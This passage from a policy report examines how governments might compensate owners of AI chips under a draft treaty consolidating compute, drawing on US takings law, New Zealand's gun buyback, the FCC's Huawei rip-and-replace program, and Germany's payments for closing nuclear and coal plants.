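Smith also let Slide Fire seek the cost of destroying the devices, but only because the rule was unlawful. Owners who destroyed or moved chips under a valid law could not use that argument. Smith notes that Congress exempted existing machine guns in 1986 partly to avoid a large compensation bill. A consolidation law could hardly exempt existing chips, since those are the ones it would need to control.

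### How the law would treat the four outcomes

Owners of destroyed chips would have the best claim. They could cite *Horne* if the government seized the chips first, and the bump-stock rulings if it ordered owners to destroy them. The government would probably argue that it may destroy dangerous goods without paying. A lower court accepted that argument in the first round of the bump-stock litigation, and the appeals court left the question open. If another country destroyed the chips, as the draft treaty sometimes permits, an owner would probably have no takings claim against the United States.

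If the law required chips to stay switched off, a compensation claim could depend on whether the shutdown was meant to be permanent. Smith treated the bump-stock rule as permanent because the government had designed it to be, even though the Supreme Court later struck it down. The draft treaty's shutdown is meant to end when inspectors can tell permitted from prohibited use, so a court would probably call it temporary and apply *Penn Central*. In the earlier calculation, a three-year shutdown cost owners half the value of their hardware. A loss of that size would help their case but wouldn't guarantee a win.

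**Restriction in place** would give most owners a weak claim, since it reduced hardware income by only about an eighth in that calculation. They might have a slightly better claim over monitoring equipment. In *Loretto* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a law forcing a landlord to accept a cable box on her building was a physical taking, however little space the box took up. An owner required to let officials attach devices to a cluster could make the same argument, but would probably receive only the value of the space the devices occupied.

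Owners who had to move their chips would keep title to them, so they too would probably have to rely on *Penn Central*. Courts generally do not compensate a business for moving costs, even when the government takes its premises. An owner would have a better case if the government took the chips into its own custody.

Under American law, owners would thus receive compensation most reliably if their chips were destroyed, which the draft treaty mostly avoids. A government that wanted to compensate owners for having their chips restricted or relocated would probably need to pass a law providing for it.

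### The tug, the pepper and the laundry

*United States v. Cors* (1949), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a 47-year-old steam tug that the government requisitioned in October 1942 to heat fuel oil for warships. The owner had bought it for $2,875 that March and spent about $5,700 on repairs. He wanted $20,000, and the government offered $9,000. A lower court set the tug's market value at $15,500, of which $5,000 came from wartime harbor traffic and the government's need for vessels.

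The Supreme Court held that the government need not pay for the part of a price rise that its own demand had caused. Justice William O. Douglas called that increase "a hold-up value, not a fair market value". The owner could still claim the value of his repairs and any general rise in prices. The Court could not set a final figure because the lower court had not worked out how much of the $5,000 was due to government demand.

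The calculation would be difficult for chips as well. If governments started buying them for monitored facilities, *Cors* would let the United States subtract the resulting rise in price from what it pays owners. It is less clear whether it could subtract a rise caused by a cap on production, because the government would then have restricted supply rather than added to demand. Prices might also fall on news of a ban, and an owner could fairly argue that the government should not benefit from that drop if it need not pay for increases it caused.

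In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how much the government owed for requisitioned goods whose price was capped by law. In 1944, the War Department had requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from a company that held 17 million pounds. The legal maximum price was 6.63 cents a pound, the company wanted 22 cents, and a lower court awarded 15. The Supreme Court allowed only the legal maximum, so the company received about $50,000 instead of the $167,000 it claimed.

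The company had bought the pepper as an investment and expected its price to rise once controls ended. Justice Hugo Black called such forecasts guesswork and said that paying for them would reward owners who refused to sell during the war. The company also said the pepper had cost it 12.7 cents a pound, including storage and other expenses. Black replied that the government pays the current price whether the owner paid more or less. Under that rule, a company that bought H100s at the height of the boom would get no more for them than one that bought later at a discount.

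*Commodities Trading* does not clearly permit a government to cap chip prices and then buy chips at the capped price. The cap on pepper in that case was close to the market price when it began, it was part of economy-wide price controls, and traders could challenge it in court. The Court also left room for exceptions in cases of unusual hardship. A cap designed to make a chip buyout cheap would be much harder to defend.

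Temporary use calls for a different measure of compensation. In 1942, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, and ran it for more than three years. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award of $70,000 a year in rent, plus about $46,000 for unusual damage to the plant. The owners had wanted to be paid for the fall in the laundry's market value instead. The Court pointed out that that measure could leave an owner with nothing if the property came back worth as much as before.

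The laundry had also lost its customers, because it could not serve them while the Army used the plant. The Court held that the government owed compensation for temporarily controlling these customer relationships if a buyer would have paid for them. The government would not normally owe this if it took only a building, because the owner could move the business elsewhere.

If a government took over a neocloud and ran it, *Kimball Laundry* would support a claim for rent and perhaps for the value of the neocloud's customer base. An owner of idled chips would have more trouble, because the government would not be operating the business. If a court did find a temporary taking, market rent would be a natural measure and would suit chips well, because rent normally covers depreciation. An award that ignored depreciation would leave the owner with an obsolete machine and too little money to replace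 it.

### New Zealand's price list

A buyback needs a price for every model in advance, whereas a court can price a single tug after the government has taken it. On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. According to the Auditor-General's overview, Parliament banned most military-style semi-automatic firearms on April 11 and included a buyback in the law. Police published their price list ten weeks later, on June 20, and owners had six months to claim. RNZ (2019) reports that the consulting firm KPMG advised on a "fair market value" for each model.

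The New Zealand Gazette's *Prohibited Firearms Buy-Back Price List* gave each model a base price equal to its value just before the law changed, minus the seller's profit margin. Owners received 95% of the base price for a new or nearly new gun, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition. An AR-15 rifle made by Aero Precision had a base price of NZ$3,000, so its owner could receive NZ$2,850, NZ$2,100 or NZ$750, depending on its condition. An owner could instead claim up to NZ$300 toward modifying a gun to make it legal. The equivalent for chips would be a contribution toward monitoring equipment.

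Owners handed in just over 60,000 guns and received NZ$103 million, according to Newshub's *Two questions remain unanswered following gun buyback scheme* (2020). That is about NZ$1,700 per gun, including payments for parts. The NZ Herald reports a forecast total of about NZ$120 million. Police had expected administration to cost NZ$18 million, but 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police, but cost blowout* (2020) reports that they later raised the estimate to as much as NZ$35 million.

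The Auditor-General praised the program's management but could not tell how effective it had been, because nobody knew how many banned guns the country had. Police had estimated 50,000 to 240,000, according to an opposition party statement published by Scoop. The buyback may therefore have collected nearly all of them or only a quarter.

Some gun owners and dealers objected to the prices. The NZ Herald reported that David Tipple, who owned the retailer Gun City, disputed them publicly. Owners who disagreed with an assessment could escalate the dispute. The Australian shooters' group SSAA suggested in *NZ buyback plans far from watertight* that people might repair scrap guns just to sell them to the police, because the listed prices were so much higher for used guns than for broken ones. For the AR-15 above, the difference was NZ$1,350.

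A price list for chips would be shorter than one for guns, since a few companies make nearly all of them, and prices could depend largely on age instead of condition. Deducting the seller's margin would be more contentious than it was with guns, because Nvidia's gross profit makes up well over half the price of its chips. Smuggled chips would also be a problem. New Zealand refused to pay people without a firearms license for their guns, though it let them hand the guns in under an amnesty. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues proposes compensation mainly to bring hidden chips to light, and a rule like New Zealand's would deny payment to some of the people the treaty most needs to attract.

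Australia's 1996–97 buyback took in roughly 650,000 guns, about ten times as many as New Zealand's, and the government funded it by temporarily raising a health levy on income. The Sporting Shooters' Association of Australia says Australians spent their buyback money on more guns. Chip owners might similarly buy newer chips with their compensation unless the law prevented it.

Canada banned about 1,500 firearm models in May 2020, but most private owners could not claim compensation until 2026. A similar delay would cost chip owners much more, because the rent a chip can earn may fall by about a quarter every year, while a stored gun keeps much of its value.

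### One cluster under five standards

Officials writing a price list for chips would have to choose how to value them. Suppose a company bought 960 H100s for $30 million at the end of 2023, and the government buys them three years later. The company paid the same price per chip as in Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s. The cluster is just small enough that the draft treaty would make the owner move it.

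There is no reliable public market for used clusters, so the example assumes resale and rental prices for late 2026. It assumes that each chip rents for $2 an hour in the first year after the valuation, that customers use 80% of the available hours, and that electricity, space and staff cost 60 cents an hour whether or not the chip is rented. The rent halves every 2.5 years, as in the earlier calculations. The example discounts future income at 12% a year, the middle of the range of interest rates that CoreWeave pays on loans it guarantees.

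**Value of a three-year-old cluster that cost $30 million**

| Standard | Value | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cost less depreciation over six years | $15.0 million | Accounting life |
| Cost less depreciation over four years | $7.5 million | Accounting life |
| Resale price | $7.9–12.9 million | How far resale prices have followed rents down |
| Discounted rental income | $13.5 million | Three more years of rent, starting at $2 an hour |
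| Replacement cost of the same computing capacity | $13.1 million new, $6.5 million adjusted for age | How fast chips improve |
| Permitted uses only | $10.3 million, or $20.2 million if rents stop falling | The treaty's effect on the rental market |

**Depreciation** is the easiest standard to apply, but it depends on how long chips stay useful, which is in dispute. CoreWeave assumes six years. Feeley notes that the neocloud Nebius switched from four years to five in January 2026, soon after the 57% fall in H100 rents mentioned earlier. Feeley argues that a borrower who cannot refinance may have only two or three years of income to repay the debt on a "six-year" asset.

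A chip may still work long after its earnings stop covering its running costs. On the assumptions above, this cluster would cover its running costs until it was about six and a half years old, or a little over five if rents kept falling as fast as they did in the index Feeley cites. Either result suggests that a four-year life is too short for this cluster, although it would earn little near the end. With a lower starting rent or higher running costs, four years could be right.

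The choice of depreciation schedule matters less for newer chips. After one year, a $30 million cluster is worth $25 million on a six-year schedule and $22.5 million on a four-year one. Since the world's stock of AI chips has more than tripled each year, most are probably closer to one year old than to three.

The **resale** figures use Feeley's assumption that resale prices follow rents. The higher one assumes that rents stopped falling in October 2025, where the index figure ends, and the lower one assumes that they kept falling at the same pace until December 2026. If rents have risen since, both are too low. Both may be too high because an older chip has fewer years left to earn rent, so its price should fall faster than its rent.

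**Discounted income** deals with that problem but is sensitive to the starting rent. At $1.80 an hour instead of $2, the cluster would be worth about $11 million, nearly a fifth less, so owners and governments would each have good reason to hire experts to dispute the rent.

**Replacement cost** is the price of buying the same computing capacity with newer chips. The calculation uses Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years. New hardware would last longer than the old cluster, so a valuer might halve the result. But the trend may not apply to whole systems. Amazon's New Carlisle site gave the earlier figure of $32,500 for servers and networking per H100-equivalent. At that price, replacing the cluster would cost about $31 million before any adjustment for age.

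Under the standard of **permitted uses only**, the cluster's value would fall from $13.5 million to $10.3 million if a quarter of it had been training models and earned half as much on other work. If the treaty also froze chip development and rents held at $2 an hour, an inference cluster would be worth $20.2 million, more than before the law. *Cors* might let the government subtract some of that increase, but it is not certain to apply. If the law required the cluster to be switched off, the owner would receive almost nothing for it under this standard.

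Courts would look for market value, so they would treat resale prices and expected income as better evidence than the owner's accounts. A legislature could choose any of these standards, as long as it paid at least what the Constitution required. Whichever it chose, the owner's lenders would be paid before the owner.

New Zealand used gun prices from just before its ban, so it did not have to value guns under the ban. Using pre-treaty prices for chips would likewise keep the treaty's effects out of owners' payments, but a fixed price list would soon become too generous because chips lose value quickly. On the example's assumptions, the cluster's expected income would be worth only about $6.7 million after one year. The listed prices would need to fall each month at a rate announced in advance, which would give owners a reason to sell early.

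## Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks

The closest precedent for making companies give up digital hardware they are already using is an American program to remove Chinese equipment from telephone and internet networks. In March 2020, Congress passed a law requiring the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, to reimburse smaller carriers for removing, replacing and destroying equipment that threatened national security. The program, widely known as "rip and replace", covers products from two Chinese makers, Huawei and ZTE. For almost three years, it had only about two-fifths of the money most carriers needed, so it also shows what happens when a government underfunds compensation.

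### Who qualified and what the FCC paid for

According to the FCC, carriers could apply for compensation only for equipment they had obtained by June 30, 2020, and only if they had no more than 10 million customers, which excluded the largest carriers.

The program pays costs "reasonably incurred" in removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment. It does not pay for the old equipment itself or for income lost during the work. For many carriers, this is probably more generous than compensation at fair market value. An old Huawei radio might fetch very little, but a carrier that removes it still needs a new one to serve its customers.

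The accounting firm Ernst & Young helps FCC staff check carriers' reimbursement claims. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), reviewers ask whether carriers typically incur the cost when switching equipment, how it compares with the alternatives, and what the new equipment can do that the old could not. The last question presumably stops carriers from using the program to buy upgrades. Reviewers also examine invoices and compare prices with a published catalog, which covers the cost of replacement, unlike New Zealand's gun price list. Carriers can claim for outside project managers but not for ordinary overheads, under the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau and Wireline Competition Bureau Joint Enforcement Advisory for Rip-and-Replace Program* (2026).

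By May 29, 2026, carriers had filed 57,743 claims and the FCC had approved $1.49 billion, or about $26,000 per claim filed. Reviews took about two weeks on average in early 2026, and the FCC has judged less than 0.1% of payments improper. Checking claims does not seem to have been a major cause of the program's delays.

### Proving that equipment was destroyed

Carriers must make the old equipment permanently inoperable and may not send it abroad in working order. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Best Practices for Equipment Disposal* (2021) bases its recommendations on risk. Carriers should wipe, destroy and recycle equipment that stores data, and destroy and recycle equipment that only processes data. They need only dismantle and recycle the rest. Equipment counts as working until the carrier has disposed of it properly. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would treat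 broken chips in much the same way.

The FCC also recommends using American disposal companies and keeping detailed inventories, shipping records and certificates of destruction. A carrier can choose other methods, but the FCC may later find them inadequate. Under the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026), a carrier has 10 days after its removal deadline to certify that it has finished. An inspector visits every carrier at some point, and carriers must keep their records for at least 10 years after the last payment.

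Some carriers have lost track of equipment. Texas 10, a broadband company, certified that it had disposed of all of the equipment, although it had lost some items and never found them. It agreed to pay $10,000, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Texas 10, LLC* (2026). The company had not claimed any money for the lost items and cooperated once the FCC asked about them. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports a similar settlement for $11,000, and the law firm Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor July 2026* describes another in Louisiana for $10,000. The FCC has also proposed a $14,000 penalty for a carrier that refused to let inspectors into two of its premises.

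These penalties were mild, since the FCC can demand back everything it has paid a carrier that breaks the rules and does not correct the violation. Similar penalties would hardly deter anyone from hiding AI chips worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Small losses would also matter more with chips, because one missing server with eight H100s would be half the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

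### Delays while the program was underfunded

Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020 to reimburse carriers, before any had applied. Carriers later requested $5.6 billion, of which the FCC approved $4.98 billion in July 2022, according to Next TV's *FCC Is $3 Billion Short on Rip-and-Replace Funds*. Carriers with up to two million customers had priority. The FCC denied an otherwise eligible applicant because it exceeded that size, and allotted each carrier in the priority group 39.5% of its approved costs.

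Carriers had a year from their first payment to finish the work, but had money for only about two-fifths of it. Hill reports in *CCA, seven other orgs call for full rip-and-replace funding* that industry groups warned some carriers could not start without more money because they might end up "stuck mid-stream with no path forward and no path back".

The table shows how the problem grew during 2024. The earlier figures come from Light Reading's *FCC warns of 'significant consequences' without more rip-and-replace funds* and the later ones from the Competitive Carriers Association's *Statement by CCA President & CEO Tim Donovan* (2024). Both cite letters from the FCC's chairwoman to Congress.

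**Effects of the funding gap on participating carriers**

| | Spring 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Could not finish without more government money | nearly 40% | 50% |
| Named the shortfall as an obstacle | 64% | 72% |
| Deadline extensions linked to the shortfall | 52 of 64 granted (81%) | 85% of requests |

Carriers had an obvious reason to blame Congress, and the association was lobbying for the money. But the FCC granted those 52 extensions at least partly because of the shortfall, so it evidently found their explanation credible.

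Many carriers kept using the banned equipment. The Senate Commerce Committee's *FCC Report Shows Urgency to Pass Spectrum and National Security Act* reports that only 12% of participants had finished by mid-2024 and that the equipment was still at more than 6,000 sites. According to the Competitive Carriers Association, other carriers shut down parts of their networks, including some that were the only provider in rural areas. Underfunding therefore prolonged a security risk and left some people without phone service.

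Splitting the money evenly was fair to the carriers but probably not the quickest way to remove equipment. The same $1.9 billion could have paid in full for about two-fifths of the work, starting with the most sensitive sites. If a fund for chip owners fell short, a government might likewise reduce the danger faster by paying in full for the clusters it most wanted to control. The owners left waiting would object, especially if they had to switch off their chips in the meantime.

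### Progress after full funding

In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, which it did from the Treasury in March 2025. In May, the FCC began paying the smaller carriers from a budget that covered 100% of their approved costs, and this set a new one-year deadline of May 8, 2026. The FCC had earlier denied Level 3 Communications' applications for lack of funds, but now allotted the company the remaining money, which covered 29.79% of its costs.

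The FCC repaid the loan early, after an auction of radio spectrum in June 2026 brought in $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). Wireless companies' bids covered most of the program's cost. A government that capped computing capacity could similarly auction permission to use it, but many of the bidders would be the companies seeking compensation.

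By June 2026, carriers had certified the work as finished for 53 of 126 applications, or 42%. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compares this with 13 in December 2025. The real increase was probably smaller, because the same outlet's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* describes those 13 as having started the final paperwork, which comes after certification. The Senate committee's figure of 12% in mid-2024 is a better starting point, though it counts participants rather than applications. The choice of unit matters because Viaero Wireless alone filed 22 of the applications and had finished none of them by May. Without Viaero, the completion rate would be 51%.

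Progress after full funding suggests that money had been a major obstacle, but it was not the only one. In spring 2026, about 35% of the carriers still reporting had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. Smaller shares reported labor shortages, bad weather and slow permits. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) describes individual cases. Viaero could not get enough power distribution units, partly because AI data centers were buying them. It promised to remove all its Huawei equipment by the end of 2026. Gogo, which provides wireless service to aircraft, could not run its new network alongside the old one, so it kept the old one running while it waited for software.

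Some of these problems might not have arisen if the full sum had been available in 2022, when AI companies were buying far less equipment. Carriers also report that prices have risen since they applied, and the 2025 money covered only the costs that the FCC originally approved, so some carriers may still have to pay part of the bill themselves.

In May 2026, the FCC granted 26 extensions of up to six months and said it expected no more would be needed. It granted four more in June (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*) and others by late September (Neenan 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*). The FCC had little choice if it wanted to keep rural networks running, but the repeated extensions gave carriers less reason to take each new deadline seriously.

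### Britain's order without compensation

Britain made its telecom operators pay for removing Huawei equipment. In October 2022, the government ordered 35 of them to remove it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The government's *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* also limited Huawei to 35% of premises in fiber networks by October 31, 2023. BT, one of the largest operators, had planned to spend £500 million on the removal, according to TechRadar's *BT reportedly misses deadline to ditch Huawei kit*.

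Operators also had to remove Huawei from the core of their networks, which routes traffic. The government moved this deadline from January to December 2023. Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear* reports that BT had blamed the pandemic for delays and warned that a rushed removal could cause outages. BT missed the new deadline but said it was nearly finished and on track for 2027. ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline* notes that operators could face fines of up to 10% of annual revenue, or £100,000 a day. The daily fine alone would total £36.5 million a year, which might not hurry a company facing a £500 million bill.

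It is hard to tell how well the other operators have complied. Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, collects information on their progress and reports it to a government minister, who decides whether they have met the requirements. When someone asked for a list of breaches by the four main mobile companies, Ofcom replied that it did not have one and that the responsible ministry would (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). In the United States, by contrast, the FCC publishes carriers' progress reports.

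Britain's experience suggests that large companies can carry out most of an expensive removal without compensation. It is much weaker evidence about small ones, which might have run out of money as the American carriers did. Britain also gave operators more than five years to clear their 5G networks, and they would have retired some of the equipment in that time anyway. A long deadline can therefore substitute for some compensation. A five-year deadline for consolidating AI chips would cost governments little, since many chips would be nearly obsolete by then, but it would largely defeat the purpose of the draft treaty, which sets a 120-day deadline.

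### How AI chips differ

Carriers could legally buy equivalent equipment from other makers, so replacement cost was a sensible basis for payment. A consolidation law might not let chip owners buy any substitute. If it required chips to stay switched off, the government would have to pay for the chips' value or the income they would have earned, and both are much harder to check than an invoice. The American program is a better model for relocation, where a government could reimburse owners for transport, installation and new power connections, using a price catalog and inspections like the FCC's.

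Compensating chip owners would also cost much more. In the earlier calculation for the chips that existed at the end of 2025, moving a tenth of the hardware cost about $24 billion, almost five times the FCC's approved costs. Restricting all of it in place cost 27 times the FCC's total, and destroying it cost about 165 times that total. Congress took more than two years to close a gap of $3 billion, so chip owners and their lenders would have good reason to doubt a promise of compensation that depended on later appropriations.

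Late payment would also do more damage. The smaller carriers waited 34 months from the approval of their applications to the start of full funding. At the rate assumed earlier, the rent an idle chip could earn would fall by more than half in that time. Partial payment could also bankrupt borrowers. In the earlier example of a cluster with $467 million of debt, a payment of 39.5% of market value would be about $170 million, leaving the lenders almost $300 million short.

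A government could cut the cost by excluding the largest chip owners from compensation, as Congress did with the largest carriers. This would probably save more than any other rule, because the hyperscalers own most of the chips. But the hyperscalers also have the most influence over the law, and excluding them would give them less reason than any other owner to support it.

If money still ran short, the government would have to decide whether owners could keep using their chips until it paid them. The FCC let carriers keep running banned equipment, which kept their customers connected but prolonged the security risk. A treaty meant to prevent superintelligence could hardly allow owners to continue large training runs for three years, but it could let them run existing models under supervision while they waited. That would earn them some income and reduce the compensation they needed.

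## Germany's payments for closing nuclear and coal plants

Germany offers a closer precedent than the FCC's program for assets that a law closes permanently. It has compensated owners of nuclear plants, lignite plants (which burn soft brown coal, usually near the mine) and hard coal plants, using a different method for each.

### The nuclear exit

In 2002, Germany limited how much more electricity each nuclear plant could produce. A plant had to close after using up its allowance, but the law set no closing date. Owners could transfer unused allowances to newer plants. In late 2010, parliament raised the allowances enough to keep the plants running for an average of 12 more years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament canceled the increase and set fixed closing dates, the last of them in 2022.

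Several owners sued, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). The court reasoned that the state had not expropriated the plants, because German law counts a measure as expropriation only if the state or someone else acquires the property. The state had limited how owners could use the plants. Such a limit must still be proportionate, which sometimes requires the state to compensate the owner.

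The court required no payment for the largest loss, the extra output granted in 2010, because the companies had given up nothing in return for it and had only a few months to adapt to it. The 2002 allowances, by contrast, had compensated owners for losing the right to run their plants indefinitely. RWE and the Swedish state company Vattenfall could not use up their allowances before the new closing dates, although their competitors could, so the government had to compensate the two companies. The government also owed some compensation for investments that owners had made between the 2010 vote and March 16, 2011, because they were entitled to rely on a law that parliament had just passed.

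By this reasoning, a chip owner in Germany would have a weak claim if it had only assumed that large training runs would stay legal, and a stronger one if it had bought the chips because the government had just promised it years of operation. German law also allows partial payment, whereas an American court that finds a taking normally awards full market value. Partial payment could be suitable where a treaty restricts the use of chips but still lets them run.

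### The 2021 nuclear settlement

Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* reports that the law provided up to €1 billion and that companies would not have learned the exact amounts until 2023. The law was to take effect once the European Commission approved it or gave a binding statement that it did not need approval. Commission officials sent only an informal letter, which the German environment ministry mistook for a binding statement. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* that the law had never taken effect and would not have been adequate anyway.

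The government then negotiated a settlement that paid RWE and Vattenfall €33.22 for each megawatt-hour they could no longer produce, according to *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, published by the environment ministry (BMU). According to a BMU report to parliament (2021), officials calculated the price by taking electricity prices from the spot and futures markets, subtracting the costs of one real nuclear plant, and converting the annual surpluses to a present value. This gave €23.25 after tax, or €33.22 before tax at a rate of 30%.

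Germany paid four nuclear operators about €2.43 billion in total. According to Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law*, Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. Only €142.5 million of this was for devalued investments, about half of what the companies had requested. In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's international arbitration.

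Nearly all of RWE's money was for a reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich. The reactor had not run since 1988, because of a faulty permit, and its owner had been dismantling it since 2004 (Irrek 2021). RWE was paid for the reactor's lost output because it had received the output allowance in an earlier settlement, in exchange for dropping a liability claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. The payment therefore compensated RWE for a broken bargain, much like the damages in *Winstar*.

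A government could similarly set one price for each hour that an H100-equivalent had to stay off, without examining every owner's accounts. But the nuclear allowances also fixed how much output each company had lost. Chips have no such allowances, so officials would have to decide how many years each chip would otherwise have run.

### RWE's and LEAG's lignite plants

In 2020, Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038. It agreed to pay €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, which together owned 90% of lignite capacity. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023) gives the government's reasons for negotiating with them instead of holding an auction. Each plant depends on a nearby mine, so closing plants in the order set by an auction would have disrupted the mines. An auction would also have had little competition because there were only two large owners.

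European Union law restricts state aid, meaning public support that favors particular companies. RWE argued that its payment was compensation for damage and therefore not aid. The Commission disagreed, so it could approve the payment only if Germany showed that the amount was no larger than necessary.

Germany's original calculation did not convince the Commission, which opened a formal investigation in March 2021. Germany had assumed that plants would otherwise have run for another 48 to 70 years, and in some cases it had counted profits as late as 2061. It had also left out the fixed costs of mining, which made the plants look more profitable.

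The government submitted a new calculation in December 2022. It counted profits only through 2026 and used prices from the electricity exchange. For plants that had already closed, it used prices from the two weeks before each closure. By this calculation, the profits lost on eight generating units had a present value of €2.2 billion. The payment to RWE, spread over ten installments, had a present value of €1.7 billion. The Commission excluded the profits claimed for 2026, but the remaining €2.0 billion was still more than the payment, and the Commission approved the payment in December 2023.

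The payment stayed at €2.6 billion, but its justification changed almost completely. The energy crisis also helped justify the amount under the new calculation, as average German electricity prices rose from €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022. The government claimed no lost profits for one unit that RWE had closed at the end of 2020, before the increase.

In October 2022, RWE agreed to close three large units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no additional money. In exchange, it could run two others for 15 more months while prices were high.

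LEAG's plants will close between 2028 and 2038, so Germany could not use recent prices to value their lost profits. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, the Commission approved a formula that will determine those profits when each plant closes. LEAG first receives money for extra costs, such as support for workers and restoring mines, and can now receive at most €1.75 billion in total. According to an earlier Reuters report carried by World Energy, the extra costs were about €1.2 billion, and about €550 million was set aside for lost earnings.

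A formula of this kind would suit chips better than a fixed sum. The government and the owners could agree on the formula early, then apply it to the rents that chips were earning just before the shutdown. This would be harder than it was for electricity, because chip rents have no futures market as deep as the German power exchange. The formula would also have to exclude any change in rents caused by the treaty.

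State-aid review delayed compensation for years. RWE's first installment was due on December 31, 2020, but the government could not pay it until three years later. LEAG's agreement could take effect only in November 2025, after parliament amended it, as Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025) reports. RWE and LEAG could wait because they were still earning money from other plants, but a neocloud whose chips were all switched off probably could not wait that long. An EU government planning to compensate chip owners would do well to get its method approved before the shutdown begins.

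### Evidence of overpayment

Many experts thought the lignite companies would receive too much, partly because their plants were already struggling. The think tank Sandbag estimated that German lignite plants had lost over €600 million in the first half of 2019, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German lignite plants lose more than 600 million euros*. The environmental law group ClientEarth (2019) cited Sandbag's forecast of up to €1.8 billion of further losses from 2020 to 2022 and argued that owners making no profits had no lost profits to be compensated for.

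Higher electricity prices made that forecast outdated, and by 2025 the Commission considered LEAG's plants profitable. The critics have a stronger case if one judges the deal by what the government knew in 2020. The formula behind the original sums became public only after Greenpeace requested it, according to Ember's *Germany’s flawed assumptions behind €4.4bn lignite compensation* (2021). The formula assumed that closing a plant early would save none of its fixed costs. Ember calculated that the total for both companies would have fallen from €4.4 billion to €2.1 billion if the formula had allowed for some savings, or to €2.8 billion if it had covered three years of lost profits instead of four to five.

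Some plants might have closed on about the same dates anyway. A paper by the research group Öko-Institut compared the agreement with a 2016 business plan by the previous owner of LEAG's plants. Up to 2030, some plants would close earlier than planned and others later, and the differences canceled out, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German lignite operator rejects media report*. LEAG denied that it was being overpaid.

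RWE's payment also looks generous compared with its accounts. Fourteen of its 16 units would have been fully depreciated by their closing dates under the 2020 law. The other two would have had a book value of about €570 million in 2030, less than a quarter of what RWE will receive. But book value excludes future profits and the cost of changing the mines, so it was unlikely to match the payment.

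Germany probably agreed to pay more than the plants seemed to be worth at the time, though it is hard to say how much more. Besides the closures, it got both companies to give up their right to contest the compensation, which the Commission counted as a benefit because it made the closing dates more certain. A government negotiating with the largest chip owners would probably also pay extra to avoid years of lawsuits.

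### Workers and coal regions

Germany also pays older coal workers who lose their jobs until they can draw a pension. The climate research institute MCC estimated in *Coal power companies to profit from early-retirement programme* (2019) that the planned program would save lignite companies €1.7 billion without reducing employment any faster. It found that the companies already offered early-retirement benefits, so public money would largely replace their own.

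The coal regions are due to receive much more than the plant owners, up to €40 billion by 2038 for projects such as railways and research institutes. Data centers employ few people once they are built, so consolidating chips would create less need for regional aid. Governments would still have to avoid paying costs that owners had already agreed to bear. For instance, if an owner had agreed to pay its electricity supplier a fee for ending a contract early, a public program that covered the fee would mainly help the owner.

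### Hard-coal auctions

Germany had many more owners of hard-coal plants, and they could import coal from anywhere, so it held reverse auctions, in which sellers compete by asking for less money. The government stated how much capacity it wanted closed, and each owner named the payment per megawatt it would accept to stop burning coal. The winners received what they had asked for. The law set a maximum price per megawatt, which fell from €165,000 in the first round to €89,000 in the seventh and last.

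**Four of the seven hard-coal rounds**

| Results announced | Capacity wanted | Capacity bought | Maximum price per MW | Winning bids per MW | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 4,000 MW | 4,788 MW | €165,000 | €6,047–150,000, average €66,259 | €317 million |
| April 2021 | 1,500 MW | 1,514 MW | €155,000 | all well below the maximum | under €235 million |
| July 2021 | about 2,480 MW | about 2,130 MW | €155,000 | €0–155,000, average about €103,000 | about €220 million |
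| August 2023 | 542 MW | about 280 MW | €89,000 | €45,000–85,000 | €13–24 million |

The last three totals are calculated from the prices and capacities. Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure* gives the first-round prices and lists Vattenfall's large Moorburg plant among the winners. Moorburg had opened only in 2015, so even the owner of a fairly new plant was willing to close it.

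Competition kept prices down at first in the coal phase-out auctions. Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator, described the first round as heavily oversubscribed in *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). By the third round, it received fewer bids than it wanted. Its *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) explains that some plants were closing or switching fuel outside the auctions. Every bid won, including one at the maximum price, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German coal exit on track despite weak third phaseout tender*. The average price was more than 50% higher than in the first round.

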